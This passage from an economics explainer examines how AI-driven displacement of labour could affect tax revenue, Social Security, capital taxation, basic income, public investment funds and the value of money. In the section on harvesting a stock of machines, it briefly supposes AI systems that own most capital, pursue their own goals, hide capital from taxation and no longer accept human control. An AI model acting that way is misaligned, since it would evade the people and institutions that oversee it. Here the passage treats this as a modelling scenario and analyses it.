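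Without any growth, the fall in the labour share in Citrini's memo would lower revenue by only about 5% at these tax rates, but federal receipts in the memo are 12% below projections. Most of that shortfall therefore has to come from the recession, or from losses concentrated among people who pay unusually high taxes. ITIF similarly calculates that the labour share would have to fall sharply before revenue dropped below the previous year's level. But the government's spending commitments grow every year, so revenue could stay above that level and still not keep up with them.

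### What forecasters expect

The Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 outlook assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. This helped raise its forecast of average GDP growth from 1.6% to 1.8%, according to the think tank Third Way. Because the outlook treats AI as a small benefit, it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI displaced large numbers of workers.

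The Budget Lab at Yale estimates that if GDP grew by 3.3% a year and labour's share of income fell, federal revenue in 2030 would be up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, above the CBO's projection. The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, according to the extracts in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The shift towards capital would therefore cancel about half of the revenue that growth would otherwise add. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the $216 billion with a projected deficit of $2.2 trillion for 2030.

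Longer forecasts are more hopeful but come with large deductions. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, in a 2026 working paper for Brookings, find that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut annual deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%. They then consider five ways in which AI might differ from an ordinary productivity boom:

- People live longer and draw pensions for more years.
- Income shifts from labour to capital.
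- More people leave the workforce and need support.
- Interest rates rise.
- An AI arms race increases defence spending.

Together these could cancel more than half of the improvement, leaving a deficit above 4% of GDP. Support for displaced workers could also be expensive. An earlier Yale study found that productivity growth of 2.5% a year could eventually bring debt down relative to GDP, but Fortune (2026) reports that fully reversing the rise in debt would require the government to give those workers no extra help.

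Countries that import their AI could do worse. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues) simulates an average OECD country and finds that tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower. Including the cost of support for displaced workers, the net loss reaches 28% in the worst case. In the simulation, some profits go to foreign AI companies that the local government cannot tax, and some benefits reach consumers as lower prices or free services. The United States is home to many of the companies that would receive such profits, so results for an average OECD country are a poor guide to its budget.

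### Pensions that depend on payrolls

Payroll-funded pensions can run short even when the government's total revenue is rising. Suppose three workers each earn $60,000 a year and pay 12% of it towards one retiree's pension, for a total of $21,600. If AI reduces total pay by 10%, the same contribution rate raises only $19,440. The government then has to cut the pension, raise the rate to 13.3%, or find the money elsewhere. Higher profits help only if the law lets the pension system use the taxes on them.

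Social Security, the US state pension, is funded mostly by a tax on wages. Employers and workers together pay 12.4%, but only on the first $184,500 of a person's earnings in 2026. If AI raises a lawyer's salary from $300,000 to $400,000, Social Security collects nothing extra. This is why, in calculations by Dynan and colleagues, unequal growth can reduce the federal debt without helping Social Security much. The cap also limits the lost revenue if the lawyer loses her job, because Social Security was taxing only part of her salary. For each dollar of lost pay, replacing office clerks would therefore reduce Social Security revenue more than replacing lawyers would, but it would reduce income tax revenue less.

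Pensions adjust slowly when pay falls. A new retiree's pension depends on the general level of wages during her career, so lower wages eventually reduce what the system owes. After retirement, pensions rise with prices. In late 2026 prices were rising faster than hourly pay, so existing retirees' pensions were growing faster than the pay that funds them. Workers displaced by AI for years would also earn smaller pensions, unless Congress changed the formula.

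Social Security has reserves to cover a shortfall, but it was already using them up before AI had displaced many workers. A discussion paper summarised by the research library Altiorem puts the reserves at $2.72 trillion and estimates that AI could exhaust them up to 3.8 years before the projected date of 2034. The paper's most severe scenario also has US share prices falling by 83% to 96%, so 3.8 years is best read as an extreme case. Once the reserves are gone, current law allows Social Security to pay out only what it collects, so benefits would be cut automatically unless Congress acts.

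OpenAI has also warned that lower payroll tax revenue would put Social Security, Medicaid and food assistance at risk, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. The warning applies most to Social Security, because Medicaid and food assistance rely on general taxation, and the government could pay for them from taxes on AI profits without changing how it funds them.

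### What earlier shocks did to public budgets

There is little evidence that past automation caused a lasting collapse in national tax revenue. *Automation and Taxation*, by the economists Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, covers 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. Until 2007, the spread of industrial robots was associated with lower incomes and lower tax revenue. The economists found no such effect from robots after 2008. In that later period, computers and communications equipment raised capital income but had no clear effect on taxation. Governments could change their tax laws during these two decades, so steady revenue may partly reflect their response to automation. And robots mostly replaced factory workers, who pay less income tax than the professionals in RAND's study.

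Local budgets have been much more fragile. In *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (2017), Feler and Senses examined American areas that faced growing competition from Chinese imports. Incomes, house prices and business activity fell, reducing the property and sales taxes on which local governments depend. Local governments then spent less on public services, and state and federal aid made up for only part of the lost revenue. They could not borrow to cover the rest, because state and local governments generally have to keep their operating budgets close to balance.

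Dynan and colleagues expect AI to spread job losses more evenly across the country than Chinese imports did, which would make such local spirals less likely. But in their scenario with a 2% loss of workers, about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time, compared with 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs lost to the China shock between 2000 and 2007. Some places would still be more exposed than others. If Chen is right that mortgage trouble would appear first in cities such as San Francisco and Seattle, those cities' property tax revenue could fall while AI profits were raising federal revenue.

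## Whether redistribution from capital income can last

If AI moves income from workers to owners, a government can tax the owners and redistribute the money, and it can raise more as income from AI grows. Suppose output grows from 100 to 133 while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Total wages stay at about 60, and owners gain about 33. If the government taxed a third of that gain, it would have 11 to redistribute, and owners would still have 22 more than before.

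Capital owners who save most of their gains use them to buy more capital, so they receive an even larger share of the next year's income. High returns make redistribution easier to afford but also increase the wealth and influence of the people who would pay for it.

### How high returns concentrate wealth

The French economist Thomas Piketty made this problem famous in 2013 by comparing r, the return on wealth, with g, the growth rate of the economy. Suppose r is 6% and g is 3%. If a family spends 1% of its fortune each year, the fortune grows by 5%, and after 36 years it has doubled relative to the economy. If the family spends 3%, the fortune only keeps pace with the economy. A return above the growth rate therefore concentrates wealth only when rich families save much of the return and pay little tax on it.

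Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty's account of inequality, though wrong about the past, will probably be right about the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Heavy saving by the rich therefore pushed down their returns in the past. Once robots can do the work, returns can stay high however much the rich save.

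Capital ownership is already concentrated. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of listed shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. Small savers also have little access to private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. After full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

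Wealth can become more concentrated long before machines do everything. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, model households that build up fortunes until some misfortune, such as a spendthrift heir, wipes them out. Automation makes firms want more capital, and savers supply it only at a higher return. In the simplest version of the model:

return on wealth − savers' impatience = p × θ × capital share

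Here p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, θ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending, and the capital share excludes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If p is 4% and θ is 2, a rise in the capital share from 20% to 30% widens the gap from 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points. Fortunes then grow faster and become larger before their owners lose them. Wages can stagnate because part of the gain from automation goes to owners of capital through the higher return.

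In a fuller version of the model, the automation of routine jobs since 1980 accounts for about three quarters of the rise in inequality among the highest incomes. The income needed to enter the top 0.1% rises in the model from 3.5 to 4.5 times the income needed to enter the top 1%. Automation's true effect is probably smaller, because Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation high enough to explain the whole fall in the labour share, which also has other causes. They estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, although interest on safe government debt fell. Owners can therefore earn high returns even when interest rates are low.

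The economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel move too quickly to an economy in which labour earns almost nothing. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), he points out that this would normally require adding machines to remain worthwhile for their owners forever. If computer chips lose 30% of their value each year because better ones appear, and savers want a further 3%, every new chip has to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. Once returns drop below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%. This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will reach zero, but even a capital share of 70% would leave most people with a small part of national income if ownership stayed as narrow as it is now.

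### Who ends up paying a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. Albrecht objects that workers could end up paying it. Suppose savers will spend their money unless they can earn 4% after tax. With a 25% tax on returns, an investment has to earn 5.33% before tax. Firms abandon projects that earn less, so workers have less equipment and produce less, and their wages fall.

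Suppose output starts at 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. Equipment loses 10% of its value each year, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 1. The tax then has these long-run effects:

- the yearly cost of using capital rises from 14% to 15.33% of its value
- output falls from 100 to 94.1
- wages fall from 60 to 56.5
- the tax raises 3.3

Workers lose 3.5 in wages, so they are slightly worse off even if the government gives them all the revenue.

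The economists Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley concluded in 1985 and 1986 that the best long-run tax rate on capital is zero. The short run is different because owners cannot undo investments they have already made. As Hemel (2024) explains in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, the best rate is zero before anyone has decided how much to save, and 100% once all those decisions are in the past. Governments always face a mixture of old wealth and future saving.

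Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, re-examined the original models and found that the zero rate often does not follow from them. The result depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between years when returns change. If it is below one, owners who expect heavier taxes later save more now to protect their future spending, which the government can exploit by raising the tax gradually. In Judd's model, the long-run tax is then well above zero, and it approaches 100% of wealth if the government has no other spending to finance. If the elasticity is above one, the tax falls to zero, but it may take centuries to drop below 1% of wealth.

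These extreme answers are a poor guide to actual tax rates. *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High* (Sanchirico, 2020) argues that both come from an oddity in how the models treat infinity. But Straub and Werning's reply removes the theoretical case for ruling out capital taxes altogether. The harm from capital taxes depends on how strongly saving responds to them, and the example above assumed the strongest possible response.

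Capital can also leave the country, which is a more immediate problem. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines in place but puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country has twice as much of her capital after around a decade if returns are 5% a year, and after less than a year if they are 100%. Robot factories would also be easier to move than today's factories, because they would not need skilled local workers. Countries could agree on a common tax rate, but the rewards for breaking the agreement would be larger than they are now.

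### Taxing profits above the normal return

A tax does not discourage investment if it falls only on economic rent, which is any return above the minimum needed to make the investment worthwhile. Land is the usual example, since its owners cannot make less of it or move it abroad. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel, so even a 100% tax on them would raise no more than that.

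AI companies with little competition could earn much larger rents. One way to tax these rents is a profits tax that lets firms deduct investments in full, with a refund if they make a loss. At a 40% tax rate, a $100 project costs its owners $60, because the government pays the other $40. If the project returns $110, the government takes $44 and the owners keep $66, the same 10% return they would have earned without the tax. The government in effect owns 40% of each project, and the tax does not change which projects are worthwhile.

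The refunds matter because a large profit may only be compensation for risk. Suppose ten start-ups invest $1 billion each, nine fail, and the tenth earns $11 billion. The winner's $10 billion profit looks excessive, but investors as a group gained only $1 billion on the $10 billion they put in. If they had expected a tax to take most of the winner's profit without refunding the losers, they would not have funded any of the ten. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) favours taxing rents heavily but acknowledges that governments have trouble identifying them and treating gains and losses alike.

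### From taxing pay to taxing purchases

Korinek and Lockwood expect the tax system to change in two stages. In the first, AI displaces labour but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on pay then raise less and less, even at the rate that brings in the most money:

maximum revenue ÷ output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

ε measures how much people cut their hours when their hourly take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, taxes on pay can raise at most 46% of output at a labour share of 60%, 37% at a share of 45%, and under 10% at a share of 10%. All US taxes together raise about 25% of GDP. Taxes on pay alone could raise that much until the labour share fell to about 29%, but by then the tax rate would have to be nearly 88%. Governments would want another source of revenue long before that.

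Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes because they leave the reward for saving unchanged. With a 25% sales tax, $100 buys $80 of goods today. If it is saved for a year at 5%, it grows to $105 and buys $84 of goods, which is 5% more. A 25% tax on the return itself would cut the reward to 3.75%, and after 30 years the saver would have 30% less than without the tax. Owners of capital still pay a consumption tax whenever they spend their wealth. Raising all current US tax revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5%.

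Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would be efficient in an economy without labour, but point out that it could still leave capital owned by very few people. They prefer to tax capital because they want to spread power as well as spending.

Several popular proposals for taxing AI amount to consumption taxes. Korinek and Lockwood see no objection to taxing what a family pays for a robot to clean its house, or for an AI service that charges by the token (a small unit of text). They would exempt businesses, because a tax on what a factory uses makes it produce less. For the same reason, they would mostly reserve taxes on robots and computing hardware for the second stage, or for a government that cannot raise enough from consumption.

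This conclusion concerns taxes meant to raise revenue. The per-task automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend is instead meant to prevent layoffs that reduce other firms' sales. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have also proposed taxing robots to encourage inventors to develop technology that makes workers more productive, but they find that this approach stops working once AI has made labour nearly worthless.

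### Harvesting a stock of machines

In the second stage, AI systems own most capital and use its output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more data centres. Sales taxes then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood model an AI that owns all the capital, spends part of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. The government takes a fixed fraction of what the AI would reinvest, and people live on that. Taking more feeds people better this year but leaves less capital to grow, much like harvesting a forest. In the simplest version:

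best tax rate = 1 − β

β is how much people value a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. If it is 0.96, the tax is 4% of the stock each year. The rate depends on human patience and not on how productive the AI is.

Suppose the capital stock is 1,000 and grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax on the resulting 1,200 raises 48 in the first year and leaves 1,152, so both the stock and the revenue grow by about 15% a year. Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11% if they assume that people are less willing to wait for a richer future. That rate raises 127 in the first year, but its revenue grows by only 7% a year, so after about 14 years the 4% tax raises more each year.

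In Judd's model, the long-run tax on wealth is also 1 − β when the intertemporal elasticity is exactly one and the government cares only about workers. In both cases, the owner saves a fixed fraction of its wealth whatever the tax. An AI that responded to taxes by hiding its capital or moving it abroad would be much harder to collect revenue from.

In his published comment, Weinzierl asks why an AI that humans no longer controlled would let them tax it. The model leaves this question open because it assumes that the government can still collect taxes. He is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood about the case where humans remain in charge. Most rich countries already tax both consumption and capital, and he thinks taxing capital can make people more willing to accept the economic system, which may outweigh the lost investment. Korinek and Lockwood now agree that existing tax systems are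 fairly well prepared in some respects, and suggest that corporate income tax could become the basis of a harvest tax.

### What a basic income would cost

In Korinek and Lockwood's models, everyone receives an equal share of the revenue, which amounts to a basic income. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for every person in the United States would cost more than $5 trillion a year. Each payment would be slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone, but the total would be nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. It would be about 16% of US GDP, which was roughly $32 trillion a year in mid-2026.

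These are the extra tax rates needed to pay for it, if the taxes did not shrink what they fell on:

| Source of the money | Size of the source | Extra tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| All personal income | 80% of GDP | 20% |
| All consumption | 67% of GDP | 24% |
| All capital income, with a labour share of 60% | 40% of GDP | 40% |
| All capital income, with GDP a third larger and a labour share of 45% | 73% of the original GDP | 22% |

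In practice, the rates on capital income would have to be higher than those shown, because part of that income only replaces worn-out equipment. Even so, AI could make redistribution much easier. In the last two rows, the payment falls from 40% of capital income today to 22% after the boom.

The total cost also overstates how much money would change hands. With a 20% tax on all personal income, someone who earns $50,000 pays $10,000 and receives $15,000. Someone who earns $75,000 breaks even, and someone who earns $200,000 pays $25,000 more than she receives. The government could save money by scrapping existing benefits, but Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that this would move support from poor households to middle-income ones.

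The lower burden after the boom depends on the payment staying at $15,000 while the economy grows. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka conclude in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) that a basic income would have to rise with capital income to keep reducing inequality. If the economy grew by 5% a year after inflation and the payment rose only with prices, its cost would fall from 16% of GDP to 6% in twenty years. Recipients could buy as much as before but would fall far behind everyone who owned capital. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby against linking the payment to capital income, and suggest giving everyone a share of the capital itself as an alternative.

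Many people would also rather have work. Dynan and colleagues report a survey of 12,000 Americans on how people should get an income if robots did almost all paid work. In it, 39% chose a public job programme and 31% chose a universal cash payment. Weinzierl similarly prefers subsidies that encourage work, including personally meaningful work that pays little.

### What a public fund could pay

A public investment fund would give people a share of capital income without a new tax every year. If the fund is worth f times GDP and earns a return of r, its yearly income is f × r of GDP. To keep up with the economy, it has to reinvest f × g. It can pay out the rest indefinitely:

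yearly payout as a share of GDP = f × (r − g)

The payout depends on the same gap between r and g that lets private fortunes outgrow the economy. A high return is therefore not enough if growth is equally high:

| Size of fund (× GDP) | Return | Growth | Yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 3% | 6% of GDP |
| 2 | 10% | 4% | 12% of GDP |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 4% of GDP |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | Nothing |

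In the first row, the United States could pay out about $1.9 trillion a year, or $5,600 per person. Paying the full $15,000 at the same return and growth rate would require a fund worth more than five times GDP, close to the net worth of all American households.

Even the smaller fund, worth twice GDP, would take almost forty years to build if a government paid in 3% of GDP every year and reinvested all the returns. The government could borrow the money instead. At an interest rate of 4%, the fund would pay out only 4% of GDP after interest, and a 20% fall in share prices would wipe out assets worth 40% of GDP while the debt stayed the same. Dynan and colleagues also mention a proposal that AI companies make a one-off tax payment in shares, which would be faster but would require a legal definition of an AI company.

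A public fund still has advantages over a tax. Companies often shift profits abroad to avoid corporate tax, as *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) notes, but they do this to enrich their shareholders, so a government that owns shares benefits too. The fund also works as insurance, as Korinek and Lockwood point out. Its income rises if AI replaces workers, just when people need it, and if AI disappoints, the fund earns little but wages hold up. This works only if the fund owns shares in the companies that profit. Some of them may stay private for years, and a fund that invested in start-ups would have some very public failures.

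Alaska has run a small fund of this kind since 1976, when voters amended the state constitution to save part of the state's oil revenue. The fund was worth roughly $80 billion in 2025, a little more than the state's annual output. If its return exceeded economic growth by three percentage points, it could pay out about $2.4 billion a year, or $3,200 per resident, and still grow as fast as the economy. The 2025 dividend was only $1,000 because legislators spend most of what they withdraw on public services.

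Dynan and colleagues claim that public ownership is harder to reverse than a tax rate. Alaska's experience supports this for the fund itself, but not for the dividend it pays. The state constitution prevents politicians from spending the fund's capital, and that rule has lasted for half a century. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the next year the state supreme court ruled that dividends depend on a yearly decision by the legislature. Americans who relied on a national fund for most of their income would need much stronger protection for their payments.

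### Whether people would keep the power to claim a share

All these payments depend on governments continuing to make them after most people's work has stopped mattering to the economy. Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson's theory of democracy gives reason to doubt that they will. In their account, industrialisation helped to spread the vote because it gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organise. Workers can't put pressure on a government by striking if nobody needs their labour. A government that gets its revenue from a few AI companies also needs less cooperation from ordinary taxpayers, and one with robot soldiers could put down a revolt without popular support.

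Trammell and Patel describe but reject the argument that people who lose economic power will lose political power too, a view Dynan and colleagues attribute to them. They think redistribution could become easier in a democracy, because the government would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and because voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay. They also suggest that people who are not needed for production can still have power because they are able to cause destruction. That could force the rich to negotiate, but it would be dangerous to rely on it for people's income.

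Voters could also lose power while elections continue. Bell and Korinek's *AI's Economic Peril* (2023) describes a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy adopts policies that increase inequality. A later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), says inequality does this by giving rich people more influence over policy and by making everyone else discontented. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds that AI's huge need for computing has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in controlling their regulators. The loop can also run the other way, because stronger democratic institutions may reduce inequality.

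Retired people are the best evidence against the pessimistic view. Most no longer produce goods or services for the market, and they could not stop the economy by striking, yet Social Security is among the best-protected programmes in American politics. Retirees vote, and most workers expect a pension themselves and have parents who receive one. A basic income would have even more beneficiaries, who could vote against any politician who cut it.

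The comparison with retirees has a weakness, though. Dynan and colleagues explain that Social Security has this protection because Americans see its benefits as earned through people's own work and contributions, and they warn that paying for it from general taxes could damage that status. Someone who leaves school after AI has taken over most jobs would have no work record. Her claim would have to rest on citizenship or on legal ownership of part of the capital, and today's workers are much better placed to establish either than she would be.

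## Whether money would keep its value if wages shrank

A basic income or a dividend from a public fund would support people only if the money they received kept its value. Nobody promises to exchange a dollar for gold or anything else, so its value is what it buys. Economists have four main, overlapping explanations of why people accept such money and what determines its value. None of them requires wages, but in two of them money depends on government revenue, which in the United States comes mostly from wages.

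### Money that people accept because others do

William Stanley Jevons argued in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875) that people use money because barter is inconvenient. Without money, a dentist who wants bread has to find a baker with a toothache. If everyone accepts dollars, she can treat any patient and buy bread from any baker.

Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright turned this idea into a model in *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (1993). People meet at random and decide whether to trade goods for intrinsically useless tokens. Accepting a token makes sense only if enough other people will accept it later, so the same economy can end up with everyone accepting the tokens or no one accepting them.

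This explanation does not depend on wages, because landlords, pensioners and companies that buy computer chips all need a means of payment. If wages fell, a shop would sell less, but it would have no reason to refuse dollars while its suppliers and the tax office still accepted them. People usually start to doubt that others will accept a currency after prices have risen quickly.

Somalia became an extreme test of money when its government collapsed in 1991, leaving the country without a working central bank or tax system. People went on using the old shilling notes. In *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears* (2011), William Luther and Lawrence White describe how traders imported forged notes and the shilling lost value until a note was worth little more than it cost to print. Habit kept the notes in use, but someone would have had to limit the supply for them to hold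 their value.

### Central banks and the price of reserves

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in *Interest and Prices* (1898) that a central bank can steer the price level through the interest rate. Michael Woodford developed the modern version in a 2003 book with the same title. Commercial banks keep reserves at the central bank, which pays interest on them. A bank that can earn 4% on its reserves without risk will not lend at 3%, so the central bank can raise interest rates throughout the economy.

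To keep inflation stable, the central bank has to raise its policy rate by more than inflation rises. Suppose the natural rate is 1% and inflation is 2%, so the policy rate is 3%. If inflation rises to 4% and the central bank raises its rate to 6%, the real rate rises from 1% to 2% and people borrow and spend less. If it raises the rate only to 4%, the real rate drops to zero and inflation speeds up.

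Raising interest rates would still restrain spending if wages were a small part of income, because higher rates discourage companies from building data centres just as they discourage families from buying houses. If lost wages made spending collapse, the central bank might be unable to cut rates far enough to revive it, but prices would then tend to fall and each dollar would buy more.

Public debt can weaken the central bank's control over inflation. If the government owes 100% of GDP, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs it 1% of GDP a year. Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace showed in *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (1981) that if the government never raises taxes or cuts spending to cover such costs, its debt grows until investors will buy no more of it, and the central bank has to create money to pay the bills. In that case, high interest rates can lower inflation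 now but raise it later.

### Taxes that people must pay in dollars

Adam Smith noted in 1776 that a ruler could give paper money some value by requiring people to pay certain taxes with it. Georg Friedrich Knapp built a theory on this idea in *The State Theory of Money* (1905), and Abba Lerner restated it in *Money as a Creature of the State* (1947). A household that owes $10,000 in tax needs $10,000, whatever it thinks of the currency, so other people know that someone will always want their dollars.

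Taxes on profits can create demand for dollars, just as taxes on wages do. If AI moved $100 billion from workers to companies and the government taxed both at the same rate, companies would need the dollars that workers used to need for taxes. If the government taxed profits at a lower rate than wages and did not change the law, this demand for dollars would shrink.

Federal tax bills would not shrink enough to make the dollar worthless, though. At the tax rates in the earlier budget example, AI that replaced a tenth of all pay would cost the federal government 3% to 7.5% of its revenue, and people would still owe trillions of dollars a year in taxes.

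The duty to pay taxes also does little to explain how much a currency is worth. Argentina's government collects taxes in pesos, but prices there roughly tripled in 2023. Taxes give people much less reason to hold a currency than to obtain it. An Argentine company could keep its savings in dollars and buy pesos just before a tax payment was due.

### Government debt and future surpluses

The fiscal theory of the price level also starts from the government's budget, but it yields a number. Eric Leeper laid much of its groundwork in a 1991 paper, and John Cochrane gives the fullest account in *The Fiscal Theory of the Price Level* (2023). Cochrane compares government debt to a company's shares. A share is worth the profits that investors expect from the company, after a discount for waiting. Government debt is worth the primary surpluses that investors expect, discounted in the same way:

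government debt in dollars ÷ price level = present value of future primary surpluses

The debt here includes cash and bank reserves as well as bonds. If the surplus stays at a constant share of GDP, the sum simplifies to

debt the government can support ÷ GDP = surplus as a share of GDP ÷ (interest rate − growth rate)

With a surplus of 2% of GDP and an interest rate two percentage points above the growth rate, the government can support debt of 100% of GDP. If the surplus drops to 1% of GDP, the government can support debt of only 50%.

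Now suppose AI has reduced the surplus from 2% to 1% and the government still owes 100% of GDP. If interest and growth rates do not change, something else has to:

| What adjusts | By how much | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | They rise by 1% of GDP a year for good | Taxpayers |
| Spending | It falls by 1% of GDP a year for good | People who use public services or receive benefits |
| The debt itself | The government defaults on half | Bondholders |
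| Prices | They double | Anyone who holds dollars or bonds with fixed payments |

In the fiscal theory, prices rise because bondholders no longer expect to get back the full value of their bonds. They sell them and try to buy goods, houses or shares. The economy cannot produce more immediately, so sellers raise their prices. Once prices have doubled, GDP in dollars has doubled too, and debt that was 100% of GDP is now 50%.

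Inflation has to surprise lenders to save the government much money. If prices doubled over ten years, inflation would average about 7% a year, and lenders who saw it coming would demand higher interest. The government would then save much less when it replaced old bonds with new ones.

Under the fiscal theory, savers could lose purchasing power even if Citrini is right that the United States will not default, because the government can avoid default by letting prices rise.

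### How growth and interest change the sum

AI would affect the interest and growth rates as well as the surplus, and small changes in them matter a great deal:

| Primary surplus | Interest rate minus growth rate | Debt the government can support |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of GDP | 1 point | 200% of GDP |
| 2% of GDP | 2 points | 100% of GDP |
| 2% of GDP | 3 points | 67% of GDP |
| 1% of GDP | 1 point | 100% of GDP |
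| 1% of GDP | 2 points | 50% of GDP |

If AI halved the surplus but raised growth by one percentage point without affecting interest rates, the government could support as much debt as before. If interest rates rose by about as much as growth, as the Congressional Budget Office expects, the benefit of faster growth would disappear.

The surplus is a small difference between two large numbers, revenue and spending, so it is very sensitive to revenue. In the earlier example, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 45% lowered revenue per dollar of output by about 8%. Revenue that started at 18% of GDP would drop to about 16.6%, and a surplus of 2% of GDP would shrink to 0.6%, enough to support debt of only 30% of GDP. But if AI also made the economy 8% larger and the government spent no more dollars than before, the surplus would return to its original dollar amount. Falling wages are therefore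 a much greater threat to money if the economy doesn't grow.

The fiscal theory is hard to apply to the United States, which has no primary surplus. Its deficit is about 6% of GDP, and only around half of that is interest. Investors who hold its debt must either expect large surpluses later or value the bonds' safety enough to accept a low return.

They could also expect interest rates to stay below growth. The discounted sum then has no finite value, and, as Olivier Blanchard explained in *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* (2019), a government can run small deficits while rates remain below growth. If debt is 100% of GDP and the interest rate is one point below growth, a primary deficit of 1% of GDP keeps debt at the same share of GDP.

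Willem Buiter rejected the whole theory in *The Fiscal Theory of the Price Level: A Critique* (2002). He argued that a government, like a household, has to be able to repay its debt at any price level, and must set its taxes and spending accordingly. Supporters reply that the equation describes how investors value bonds and doesn't limit what the government may do. Nobody can observe the surpluses that investors expect, so a supporter can explain almost any burst of inflation by saying that expectations changed. Japan's experience also fits poorly with a simple version of the theory. Its government has owed more than twice the country's GDP since about 2010 and has run repeated primary deficits, but prices hardly rose until 2022.

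Past currency collapses give the theory more support. Sargent's *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (1982) examines Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany after the First World War, where governments had paid for huge deficits by printing money. Inflation stopped abruptly when they committed to sound budgets and stopped borrowing from their central banks. In Austria, the stock of banknotes grew more than sixfold in roughly the two years after prices stabilised, because people were willing to hold the currency again. These episodes suggest that persistent deficits paid for with new money are much more dangerous to a currency than a low labour share.

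The fiscal theory does not require wages either. Taxes on profits or purchases, or the returns of a public fund, could supply the surpluses. The danger is that a government might keep a tax system that relies on wages after wages had shrunk, and refuse to cut spending. Prices would then rise until the real value of its debt matched the smaller surpluses.

### Whether a lower labour share slows money down

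Chen links wages directly to money in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, the March 2026 paper that also supplied the earlier formula for borrowers' risk of default. Chen argues that the velocity of money falls when the labour share does. Velocity is nominal GDP divided by the stock of money, so an economy with $100 of money and a GDP of $140 has a velocity of 1.4.

Chen's formula, before any redistribution by the government, is

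velocity = V₀ × [0.85 × labour share + 0.15 × capital share]

The numbers 0.85 and 0.15 are the fractions of their income that workers and owners spend, and V₀ is a fixed starting value. Chen points to the fall in the velocity of M2 from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025. M2 is a measure of money that covers cash, most household deposits and some money-market funds.

The main flaw is that the bracket measures only consumption, whereas GDP also includes investment, government purchases and trade. Suppose owners use $10 that workers would have spent on groceries to build part of a data centre. GDP is still $140, so velocity is still 1.4. If nobody spends the $10, GDP falls to $130 and velocity to 1.3. That is an ordinary shortage of demand, which would show up in the GDP figures. Velocity can fall while GDP grows only if the stock of money, which the formula leaves out, grows even faster.

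The numbers do not fit well either. Chen's table gives V₀ as 1.41, the actual velocity in 2025, and the labour share as 56%. With these values, the formula gives a velocity of 0.76 instead of 1.41. It also implies that consumption is 54% of output, although the same table puts it at 68%. This is partly because the formula assumes that owners spend only 15% of their income, while the research Chen cites estimates that they spend 30% to 40% of an extra dollar.

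Even if Chen's formula is right, the labour share explains only part of the decline in velocity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labour share fell by about ten points between early 2000 and the autumn of 2025. In the formula, that lowers velocity by 12%, a third of the 36% fall since 1997. Consumption, which is supposed to link the labour share to velocity, rose over those years from about 65% of US GDP to 68%.

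The fall in velocity has several other causes:

- **A high starting point.** In the 1990s many Americans moved savings from bank deposits into share and bond funds, which M2 leaves out. The same GDP then rested on less measured money, so velocity was unusually high in 1997.
- **Low interest rates.** When safe bonds paid almost nothing, as they did for most of the 2010s, people lost little by leaving money in the bank.
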